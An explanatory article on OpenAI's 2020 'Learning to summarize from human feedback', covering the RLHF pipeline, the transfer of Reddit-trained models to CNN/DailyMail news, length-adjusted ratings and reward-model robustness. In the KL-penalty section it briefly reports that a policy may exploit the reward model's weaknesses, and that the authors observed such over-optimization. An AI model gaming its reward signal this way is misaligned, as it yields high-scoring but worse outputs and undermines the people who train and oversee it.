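# How summarization models trained on Reddit preferences transferred to news articles (Stiennon et al., 2020)

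## How were the models trained, and what was tested on news?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) counts summarization among the method's early breakthroughs. Developers now use the method as one of several stages in making a raw language model useful.

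In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. They then had the same models summarize news articles, with no further training. The model that writes the summaries is called the *policy*, and the model that scores them is called the *reward model*.

### Why imitation was not enough

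At the time, developers usually started with a language model pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. They then fine-tuned it on human-written examples of the task, adjusting the model to make those examples as probable as possible. Stiennon and colleagues saw several faults in this objective. It doesn't distinguish invented facts from harmless choices of synonym. It rewards the model for reproducing bad human summaries as well as good ones. And a model trained only to continue human text can make mistakes when it has to continue its own.

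The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, was no better as a training target. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, and its scores correlate poorly with human judgments of quality. The OpenAI team wanted to train on human judgments instead.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described an earlier OpenAI project that trained a 774-million-parameter model on up to 60,000 human choices, separately for Reddit posts and for news. The labelers, paid workers who judged the summaries, preferred the model's output to the human-written summary 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But the paper called such models "smart copiers" because they mostly copied from the source. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and its main skill was skipping greetings and other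 preamble.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. When the authors checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But they had not meant to teach the model to favor copying. They suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences because that is a fast way to confirm accuracy. Agreement rates also suggest that labelers judged quality differently from the authors. On Reddit posts, two authors picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, while an author and a labeler did so 38% of the time, with 25% expected by chance. These figures come from the appendix; the main text gives 46% for authors and labelers, which the appendix reports for pairs of labelers. Labels also flowed into training continuously, so bad ones could affect the model before anyone noticed.

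For the 2020 project, OpenAI collected labels in large batches, retrained between them, and supervised the labelers much more closely. It hired about 80 contractors at an hourly wage, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4). Labelers were choosing between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and the percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2019. The results show that labelers applied the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did. They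 also show how subjective the task is, so a reward model's agreement with people should be judged against these rates.

### The training pipeline

All the models were transformers in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The main experiments used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Pretraining covered about 200 to 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

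**Supervised training.** The team fine-tuned each pretrained model to predict the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The filtered dataset held 123,169 posts, and the team set aside about 5% of them for validation. The resulting *supervised model* served as a baseline, as a source of summaries for people to compare, and as the starting point for both the reward model and the final policy.

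**Human comparisons.** Labelers read a post and chose the better of two summaries. The summaries came from several sources, including the supervised model, the current policy, the Reddit user's own summary and various baselines. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 such comparisons. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024), which rebuilt the pipeline, used 92,858 pairs from the released training split, about 28,000 more than the original paper reports. Most comparisons went to a single labeler because the team preferred more labels to cleaner ones.

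**The reward model.** The team took the supervised model and added a final layer that outputs one number, the score. It then trained this model to minimize the following loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a post, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are two summaries of it. The labeler preferred $y_i$, where $i$ is 0 or 1, and rejected $y_{1-i}$. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives summary $y$ of post $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. $D$ is the set of human comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

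Suppose the reward model scores one summary at 1.5 and the other at 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose the first summary about 73% of the time. The loss on this comparison is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeler chooses the first summary and $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the labeler chooses the second. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, which widens the score gap where labelers are consistent and narrows it where they are not.

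*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) traces the formula to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their underlying values. Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful. Both summaries in a pair belong to the same post, so adding the same amount to every score for that post would not change the loss. Stiennon et al. chose a zero point by convention, setting the average score of the Reddit users' own summaries to 0. A reward model's score for a single news summary therefore means little, and a fair test has to compare two summaries of the same article to see which scores higher.

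**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. It writes a summary of a Reddit post, receives a reward for the whole summary, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts its parameters in small steps to make high-reward summaries more likely. The team ran this for a million summaries. No human-written summaries are necessary at this stage, so it could draw on a larger pool of 287,790 posts. The reward was:

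$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, assigns to summary $y$ of post $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the original supervised model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the supervised model it started as. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward penalizes that movement.

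For the main runs $\beta$ was 0.05, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a divergence of 14, so the average deduction was $0.05 \times 14 = 0.7$, less than the one-point gap in the example above. The penalty was a fairly loose constraint. A log ratio of 14 means that a summary is about 1.2 million times as probable as it was under the supervised model, though this accumulates over a few dozen tokens.

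Stiennon and colleagues use this *KL penalty* to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues warn that without such a term, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Stiennon and colleagues saw this over-optimization when they optimized the policy more strongly against the reward model. The policy produced by this last step is the *feedback model*.

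### Reddit posts and news articles

The Reddit data came from the TL;DR dataset, which contains about three million posts with short summaries that the posters had added under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The team removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts of more than 512 tokens. It also kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on judgments of quality. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships, and one forum, r/relationships, supplied 54% of the total. A typical post is a first-person account of a personal problem that ends with a request for advice.

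The news articles came from CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM), then the most common benchmark for summarization. They are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) reports an average of 781 tokens per article and 56 per summary. The dataset's *reference summaries*, the human-written summaries that serve as the standard, are the bullet-point highlights the two news sites printed with their stories. These can be poor summaries because an editor could assume that the reader had just seen the headline.

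The team trained on Reddit posts rather than CNN/DM, the better-known news dataset they used for testing, because they considered news too easy. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to mark the most important sentences in 100 CNN/DM articles, and nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third of the text. This makes it hard to beat *lead-3*, a baseline that copies the first three sentences. In tests by See and colleagues, lead-3 scored 40.3 on one version of ROUGE, while their own best model scored 39.5. OpenAI's labelers even preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries. *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (2024) includes the same criticism of news in general, which supplies roughly half of the datasets it surveys. Simple copying does badly on Reddit posts, so a model has to do more to get a good rating.

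Training on Reddit posts left news articles available as a test of generalization. It also meant that the models were transferred from a harder task to one where a simple method already does well.

### The test on news

The team gave the finished Reddit models news articles, each followed by "TL;DR:", and collected the summaries they produced. The reward model had not been trained on any comparisons of news summaries, and the reinforcement learning had used no news articles. OpenAI acknowledged that the pretraining data had included news articles, so only the task of summarizing them was new to the models.

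The systems in the comparison differed in their training and also in how much of an article they received:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Longest input |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | None; the input included example articles with good summaries | 1,999 tokens |
| Supervised model (Reddit) | Imitation of Reddit summaries | 512 tokens |
| Feedback model (Reddit) | The same, then reinforcement learning on Reddit | 512 tokens |
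| Supervised model (news) | Imitation of CNN/DM reference summaries | 1,999 tokens |

The team also included lead-3, the reference summaries and outputs from T5, a Google model fine-tuned on CNN/DM.

The 512-token limit meant that the Reddit models lost a third or more of an average-length article. The lost text came from the end of the story, which makes the loss less serious because news articles usually put the most important information first. See and colleagues found that their own model scored significantly higher on ROUGE with the first 400 tokens of each article than with the first 800. The shorter input may have done the Reddit models little harm, and it could even have helped by focusing them on the opening.

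Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The main Reddit evaluation had measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the reference. The team judged such direct comparisons unsuitable for news because the feedback models' summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on CNN/DM. They also changed the instructions slightly. Labelers were to put less weight on smooth sentences, to avoid penalizing references that were originally bullet points. They were also to put less weight on matching the purpose of the original, which matters more for posts asking for advice. If the reduced weight on smoothness affected the ratings, it probably favored the references and the models that imitated them.

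High ratings in this test would establish *policy transfer*, meaning that a policy trained on one kind of text writes good summaries of another. They would not establish *reward-model transfer*, meaning that a reward model trained on one kind of text predicts human preferences on another. The reward model scored only summaries of Reddit posts during training, and it was not used to write the news summaries. A policy could learn general habits on Reddit, such as covering the main events and not making things up, and apply them to news even if the reward model's scores there were close to random. A reward model could also rank news summaries sensibly even if the policy could not write good ones. Testing the reward model requires a separate set of human choices between news summaries. The team collected one for evaluation only, and Huang and colleagues found it in the validation part of the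 released data.

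## How good were the Reddit-trained models' news summaries?

Labelers gave the larger feedback model's news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality. The supervised model of the same size that had learned from Reddit scored 4.41, and the one that had learned from news scored 5.40. Stiennon and colleagues list these averages in an appendix, together with the length of the summaries and an estimate of how much each system's rating rises as its summaries get longer:

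| System | Overall quality (1–7) | Mean length in characters (standard deviation) | Rise in rating per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (Reddit), 6.7 billion parameters | 4.41 | 127 (31) | 0.38 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion | 4.60 | 142 (36) | 0.30 |
| Feedback model (Reddit), 6.7 billion | 5.25 | 175 (30) | 0.87 |
| Supervised model (news), 6.7 billion | 5.40 | 300 (103) | 0.37 |
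| Reference summaries | 5.54 | 314 (119) | 0.14 |
| T5 (news), 11 billion | 5.92 | 316 (95) | 0.30 |
| Lead-3 (first three sentences) | 6.23 | 475 (114) | 0.34 |

The comparison between the two Reddit models is the cleanest test of human feedback because both started from the same pretrained model, learned from Reddit posts, and received equally shortened articles. Reinforcement learning on human preferences raised the news score by 0.84 points. It also helped at the 1.3-billion-parameter size, where the feedback model scored 4.86 and the supervised model 4.26. This smaller feedback model also beat a supervised Reddit model five times its size. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the team trained the supervised Reddit models at lower numerical precision, but they estimate that this mattered less than a 20% difference in model size would.

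Training models to imitate Reddit summaries did little to improve their news summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, the supervised Reddit model scored lower than the pretrained model, which had no summarization training (4.41 against 4.60). At 1.3 billion, it scored slightly higher (4.26 against 4.11). The lower score doesn't establish that Reddit training did harm, because the pretrained model had the advantage of seeing news articles with good summaries in its prompt. But the prompt held only 1,999 tokens, probably enough for only one or two examples of average length. Training on more than 100,000 Reddit summaries seems to have helped with news no more than those few examples did.

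### Correcting for length

Longer summaries have an advantage in ratings like these because they can cover more of the article. Across systems, coverage ratings rose and fell with overall quality ratings, while every model did well on coherence. Labelers rated overall quality by how well a summary represented the original, with no instruction to adjust for length. In OpenAI's next summarization project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), labelers judged how good each summary was given its length.

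The feedback model's news summaries were short because it was trained on a Reddit task that limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the models ended up writing as much as the limit allowed. The model kept to a similar length on news, which probably lowered its ratings.

The slopes in the table allow a rough correction. If a system has average rating $q$, mean length $\ell$ and slope $s$, its predicted rating at length $L$ is:

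$$\hat{q}(L) = q + s\cdot\frac{L-\ell}{100}$$

For the feedback model at the length of the reference summaries, this gives $5.25 + 0.87 \times (314-175)/100 \approx 6.46$. The predictions below come from applying this formula to the published averages and slopes, and do not appear in the paper:

| System | At 175 characters | At 314 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback model (Reddit) | 5.25 (observed) | 6.46 |
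| Supervised model (news) | 4.94 | 5.45 |
| Reference summaries | 5.35 | 5.54 (observed) |
| T5 (news) | 5.50 | 5.91 |

The 6.46 estimate is not very reliable. A length of 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above the feedback model's average, so the model wrote almost nothing that long. Extending the same line to the length of lead-3 gives a rating of 7.86, above the scale's maximum of 7. The smaller feedback model has an even steeper slope, 1.28, which would give it 6.75 at 314 characters and put it ahead of the larger one. The slopes also compare a system's longer summaries with its shorter ones, which cover different articles, and some articles may be easier to summarize well at length.

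Adjusting the other systems to a summary length of 175 characters requires less extrapolation. That length is only 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations below average for the news-trained supervised model, the references and T5, so each has a fair number of summaries that short.

On these figures, the feedback model beats the same-size news-trained model by 0.31 points at 175 characters and by 1.01 at 314. It is 0.10 behind the human-written references at the shorter length but 0.92 ahead at the longer one, so that comparison depends on which length the scores are corrected to. OpenAI announced that, controlling for length, people rated the model's news summaries above the references. This is true only with the long extrapolation to 314 characters. At 175 characters the result is close to a tie, and the 0.10 gap is too small to call, as the table of averages has no standard errors. Stiennon and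 colleagues' more careful statement that the model nearly matches T5 at similar lengths fits the 0.25-point gap at 175 characters.

The length correction also bears on an objection from peer review. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer concluded from the news results that training on news was still necessary. The authors replied that the news-trained model scored slightly higher only because its summaries were longer. The estimates at 175 characters support their reply for this comparison. But T5, which was also trained on news, stays ahead of the feedback model unless one accepts the extrapolation to 314 characters.

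Length accounts for between a fifth and a half of the feedback model's advantage over the supervised Reddit model. The formula predicts that the gap would shrink from 0.84 points to 0.66 if the supervised model's summaries were as long as the feedback model's, and to 0.42 if the feedback model's summaries were as short as the supervised model's. On Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of the advantage.

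### The references were a low bar

The paper's abstract describes the news summaries as "nearly as good as the human reference". The ratings support this, but labelers rated the references lower (5.54) than the first three sentences of the article, a baseline called lead-3 (6.23). Much of the difference is because lead-3 is about 50% longer, though Stiennon and colleagues estimated that it would still score 5.68 at the references' length.

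The researchers suspected a labeling error, so they checked a sample of 143 comparisons between lead-3 and the reference summaries. Labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher in 20 of them, and the reference at least three points higher in only 7. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The researchers thought the labelers' explanations made sense. Without these 20 cases, the references would have gained about half a point relative to lead-3, so a fairly small number of very bad references accounts for most of the deficit.

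Both faults probably come from using website highlights as summaries, and the dataset also omits the headlines that accompanied them. One of the paper's sample articles is about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference describes what the robots are made of and who first built them but never mentions the company or the event, and it received a 3. The feedback model's single sentence about the company hiring the robots received a 5, and lead-3 received a 7. The news-trained supervised model also left out the company and the event, and received a 4. It was trained on thousands of highlights like the reference, so its score is also a low standard for comparison.

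Raters with no connection to OpenAI had a similar opinion of the references. For *SummEval* (2020), three people who had written research papers on summarization rated summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles from 1 to 5. Lead-3 and T5 both scored higher than the references on all four scales. Lead-3 scored 4.16 for coherence, against 3.26 for the references, and 4.14 for the choice of important content, against 3.77. The references often included links and teasers for other stories.

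*References Matter* (2025) compared the original highlights for these 100 articles with ten more human-written summaries of each article. When the researchers scored each human summary against the others with a version of ROUGE, the scores for a single article spanned about 35 points on average, while those for the outputs of the summarization systems they tested spanned less than 20. ROUGE is a crude measure, but a spread this wide makes it hard to treat any one highlight, even a good one, as the human standard.

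A NeurIPS reviewer pointed to lead-3 and asked whether the learned models were ineffective on news or the dataset's problems were too serious for proper research. Stiennon and colleagues lean towards the second answer. They write that treating the highlights as reference summaries may be a mistake, and that if copying three sentences can match a perfect imitation of the references, it is unclear why anyone needs sophisticated methods for this dataset. Their view is reasonable, but it also limits what the transfer result can show. No trained model in the test scored as high as lead-3. The feedback model's clearest advantage over lead-3 was that its summaries were a little over a third as long.

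### Copying

Labelers liked lead-3, so a model could have earned good ratings on news by copying, as the 2019 model from Ziegler and colleagues did. To check for copying, Stiennon and colleagues found the longest sequence of bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) that a summary shares with the article in the same order, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the number of bigrams in the summary. A summary that copies whole sentences in order scores about 100%.

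| System, on news articles | Bigram overlap with the article |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion parameters | 76.2% |
| T5 (news), 11 billion | 68.8% |
| Supervised model (news), 1.3 billion | 66.0% |
| Feedback model (Reddit), 1.3 billion | 64.8% |
| Supervised model (Reddit), 6.7 billion | 56.9% |
| Feedback model (Reddit), 6.7 billion | 51.2% |
| Reference summaries | 36.8% |

The larger feedback model copied less than any other model in the comparison, so its ratings don't come from extracting sentences. That was harder than what T5 did, which scored higher but copied much more. The larger feedback model still copied more than the people who wrote the highlights, and somewhat more from news articles than from Reddit posts, where its overlap was 46.0%. The smaller feedback model copied more than the supervised Reddit model of the same size (59.5%), so human feedback didn't always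 reduce copying.

Labelers do not seem to have preferred copying for its own sake. When they compared two summaries of the same article by the news-trained supervised model, they chose the one with more copying 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. Lead-3 probably did well because the opening of a news story covers the main facts accurately.

### Other explanations for the ratings

The pretraining text included a large scrape of the web, which may well have contained some of the test articles and even their highlights. OpenAI's answer is that all of the human feedback came from Reddit. A better answer is that the pretrained-only model and the supervised Reddit model had the same exposure but scored lower, at 4.60 and 4.41. Pretraining may explain why the feedback model could handle news articles at all, but it does not by itself explain its lead over these two. The feedback may still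 have mostly taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned about news. In that case, the result would depend on having a pretrained model that knows the new domain.

The 512-token limit cut off long articles for both Reddit models, so it can't explain the gap between them. It could have helped or hurt them against the news-trained model, but the paper doesn't test them with longer inputs, which would settle the question.

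The feedback model drew on thousands of hours of work by trained and supervised labelers, while the supervised Reddit model had only Reddit users' own summaries, many of them poor. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to pay the same labelers to spend the same time writing good summaries, and then train a model to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say the cost was prohibitive. Without that baseline, the 0.84-point gap on news mixes the effect of learning from comparisons with the effect of better data.

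A year later, Wu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran the missing comparison on passages from books. They had the same trained labelers write summaries and compare pairs of them, and used both kinds of data to train 6-billion-parameter models. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Labelers also made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries, so the advantage was larger per hour of work.

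If the same ratio held for Reddit posts, labelers could have written about 21,600 summaries in the time spent on the 64,832 comparisons of 2020. On books, training on comparisons already worked better than training on written summaries at around that scale, so the feedback model would probably have kept some of its lead on Reddit. The book result is weaker evidence about news, because Wu and colleagues tested their models on the kind of text they had trained them on. A model trained to imitate 20,000 careful summaries of Reddit posts might have transferred to news just as well, and the 2020 experiment cannot rule that out.

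In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the final evaluation came close to testing on the training data. As far as the blogger could tell, the people who judged the models were the same people whose preferences had trained the feedback model. The models that the feedback model beat had never seen any data from these labelers, on Reddit or on news, so it is not very surprising that the labelers found fault with them.

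The objection has some merit for news, where labelers worked from the Reddit instructions with a few clarifications. Much of what transferred may be the particular standard in those instructions, which emphasizes covering the main points and inventing nothing. OpenAI's main safeguard was to check that labelers agreed with its researchers, but the researchers had set the standard and trained the labelers in it, so the check was not independent.

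The ratings suggest that the bias was limited, because the same labelers scored lead-3, T5, the references and the news-trained supervised model above the feedback model, even though none of these had learned from their preferences. The bias could still have inflated the feedback model's score of 5.25, and the choice of rater can matter a great deal on this dataset. In *SummEval*, experts' and crowd workers' average ratings of the same summaries had a correlation close to zero. The experts' ratings support the labelers' low opinion of the CNN/DM references, but the experts did not rate any of the Reddit-trained models, so the feedback model's score rests on the judgment of OpenAI's labelers alone.

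## Did the reward model itself carry over to news?

OpenAI tested the reward model separately on news and found that it agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. When labelers chose between two summaries of a news article, the larger Reddit-trained reward model gave their choice the higher score 66.5% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues conclude that the reward model generalizes to new datasets.

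The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model trained on news wrote both summaries in each pair at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The reward model therefore had to judge between two outputs of one system, which is harder than recognizing that one system is better than another. It had learned only from Reddit comparisons, so a test on unseen Reddit posts would show only whether it had learned Reddit preferences. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a paper on reward models that learn from weaker models' labels, calls a test on a new domain "zero-shot" when no examples from that domain are used in training or tuning.

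The table shows how often each method picked the same summary as a labeler, with standard errors. Guessing would give 50%. The Reddit pairs came from the supervised Reddit model of the same size.

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% (±2.6) | 66.9% (±4.3) |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% (±1.1) | 66.5% (±1.3) |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion | 67.5% (±1.1) | 64.8% (±1.4) |
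| Choose the longer summary | 56.9% (±0.6) | 62.4% (±1.4) |
| Choose the higher ROUGE score | 56.9% (±0.6) | 55.2% (±1.4) |
| Choose the summary more probable under the supervised Reddit model, 6.7 billion | 54.3% (±1.2) | 47.6% (±1.4) |

ROUGE scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can score poorly. On news, labelers also often thought the references themselves were poor. The reward model does better without using a reference.

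The paper's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller reward model on news, while the appendix table gives 64.8%. In the table, 62.4% is the figure for choosing the longer summary, so someone probably copied the wrong number into the main text. That number makes the smaller reward model look no better than choosing the longer summary.

The last row is a control. The reward model started as a copy of the supervised Reddit model, whose probabilities didn't predict which news summary people would prefer. Training on Reddit comparisons therefore added an ability to predict preferences that carried over to news. The supervised model may still have learned something about summary quality, though, because probability is a crude way to measure a language model's judgment and tends to favor shorter texts.

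### How good is 66.5%?

The agreement rate between labelers is an imprecise benchmark. Its standard error of 4.3 points implies it comes from only about 120 pairs of judgments, compared with roughly 1,300 for the reward model. The labelers' true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 75%.

It is also not the highest score a reward model could get. A model that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a single labeler at least as often as two labelers agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair, a share $p$ of labelers favors the more popular summary. Two labelers then agree with probability

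$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which equals 0.669 when $p \approx 0.79$. A perfect predictor of the majority would score 79%. If labelers were instead unanimous on about a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same predictor would score only 67%. The best possible score is somewhere between these two figures, so the reward model could be close to perfect or about 12 points short.

OpenAI also compared the reward model with the majority choice of at least three labelers. The larger model agreed with the majority on 80.0% of news pairs (±6.1), and a single labeler agreed with the majority of the others on 74.5% (±6.8). The errors imply only about 40 pairs, and ROUGE scored 75.0% on the same comparison despite doing badly against individual labelers. The sample is too small to show whether the model predicts the majority choice better than a single labeler does.

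### Was it only measuring length?

A simple explanation for the result is that people prefer longer news summaries and the reward model had learned from Reddit to score longer summaries higher. The larger reward model beat the length rule by 12.8 points on Reddit (69.7% against 56.9%) but by only 4.1 points on news (66.5% against 62.4%).

The gap narrows mostly because the rule of picking the longer summary works better on news. Reddit summaries were all short, while the news-trained model's summaries varied widely in length, so the longer of two often covered more of the article.

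The small lead doesn't mean that the reward model was just applying the length rule. It gave the longer news summary the higher score 64.7% of the time, and labelers chose the longer one 62.4% of the time. If length were all they had in common, they would agree when both happened to choose the longer summary or both happened to choose the shorter one:

$$0.624 \times 0.647 + 0.376 \times 0.353 \approx 0.40 + 0.13 \approx 0.54$$

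The labelers and the reward model agreed 66.5% of the time. The 54% figure assumes that their choices are independent once we know which summary is longer. That may be false even if only length affects both choices. For example, both might favor the longer summary more strongly when the difference in length is large, which would raise agreement above 54%.

The pairs in which the reward model scored the shorter summary higher allow a check that doesn't need this assumption. They make up 35.3% of the news pairs. In each of them, the labeler agrees with either the reward model or the length rule. In all the other pairs, the reward model and the length rule make the same choice, so the reward model's overall lead of 4.1 points must come from this 35.3%. If $b$ is the share of all pairs in which the labeler also chose the shorter summary, and $c$ the share in which the labeler chose the longer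 one, then:

$$b + c = 0.353, \qquad b - c = 0.041, \qquad \frac{b}{b+c} = \frac{0.197}{0.353} \approx 0.56$$

Labelers chose the shorter news summary only 38% of the time overall, but 56% of the time when the larger reward model favored it. Labelers who simply preferred longer summaries would not choose the shorter one more than half the time in any group of pairs. The 56% figure is a little over two standard errors above 50%, so it is fairly good evidence that the model had learned something besides length that also mattered on news.

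The same calculation gives 66% on Reddit, so the reward model was less reliable on news when it disagreed with the length rule. The Reddit figure is approximate because the length rule's score there comes from a larger set of pairs. The smaller reward model's result on news is 53%, too close to 50% to count as evidence. These estimates combine the published agreement rates and do not appear in the paper.

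### What the reward model had learned

OpenAI also tested the reward models on pairs of Reddit summaries in which one was meant to be better. The figures below come from the appendix tables and differ slightly from those in the main text.

When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time and the smaller one 93.1%. Swapping roles leaves the length and most of the words unchanged, so neither length nor a count of shared words would catch the error. The larger model also scored a post's first three sentences higher in their original order than shuffled 75.5% of the time.

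In another test, labelers edited summaries to improve them, and different labelers compared the versions without knowing which was edited. These labelers preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time, and the larger reward model preferred it 83.7% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the labelers. When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were nearly equal, at 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for the labelers. This is better evidence of a length bias than the overall agreement rates, because the test separates improvement from added length.

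The smaller model also favored requests for advice where they did not belong. The researchers took posts from r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories where people are not usually asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger model. The smaller model seems to have learned that such a question generally improves a summary, because its training data included many relationship posts, where a request for advice often belongs in the summary.

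The larger reward model still had faults. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

The news test probably would not have revealed faults like these, because its summaries came from a model trained to imitate news highlights, which was unlikely to ask for advice or write a headline twice. A reward model can rank such summaries accurately and still give high scores to bad ones that the news-trained model would rarely write.

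### Which changes do reward models handle badly?

Moving from Reddit to news changes the source text, and in this test it also changed the style of the summaries. Later experiments on OpenAI's data suggest that the second kind of change does more harm. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took an open-source reward model that had learned from these comparisons and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy was:

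| Posts | Summaries | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% |

Translating the posts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. The model also became more overconfident on translated summaries, as the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 14.5 to 20.0 points.

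*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), attributes the 65.69% figure to replacing words in the responses at random, but LeVine and colleagues report it for translated summaries. Accuracy also fell in their separate experiment with random insertions, deletions and replacements.

In LeVine and colleagues' random-word experiment, accuracy fell less than they expected even when they made the posts completely random. This suggests that a reward model might keep working on news articles because it judges a summary largely on its own, without comparing it closely with the source. Such a model would transfer well to new articles but would be poor at catching invented facts. OpenAI's role-swapping result is some evidence that its own reward models do check summaries against the source, though a model might spot some swapped roles because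 the new version is implausible. LeVine and colleagues also tested a different model, so their result may not apply to OpenAI's.

The design of the reward model matters as well. OpenAI's, with its added scoring layer, is an *explicit* reward model. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer. It calculates the score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

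Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model after training on preferences, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a fixed number. Developers use this form when they train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked two responses correctly:

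| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Another math dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better when the wording changed but had no consistent advantage when the subject changed. Both types fell to about chance when trained on math and tested on chat and code. The rows differ in difficulty, so comparing the two columns is safer than comparing rows within a column. This difference is probably why the implicit models trained on chat did better on math and code than on chat.

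Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training example changes the score of a new response. If the internal representations stay fixed, then for an explicit model the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle,$$

where each $h$ is the vector of numbers that represents a text and its response inside the model, and the brackets denote the inner product. The new response gains if its vector points in the direction that leads from the rejected response to the chosen one. The words themselves don't have to match. For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share, and training can even lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one but uses different words.

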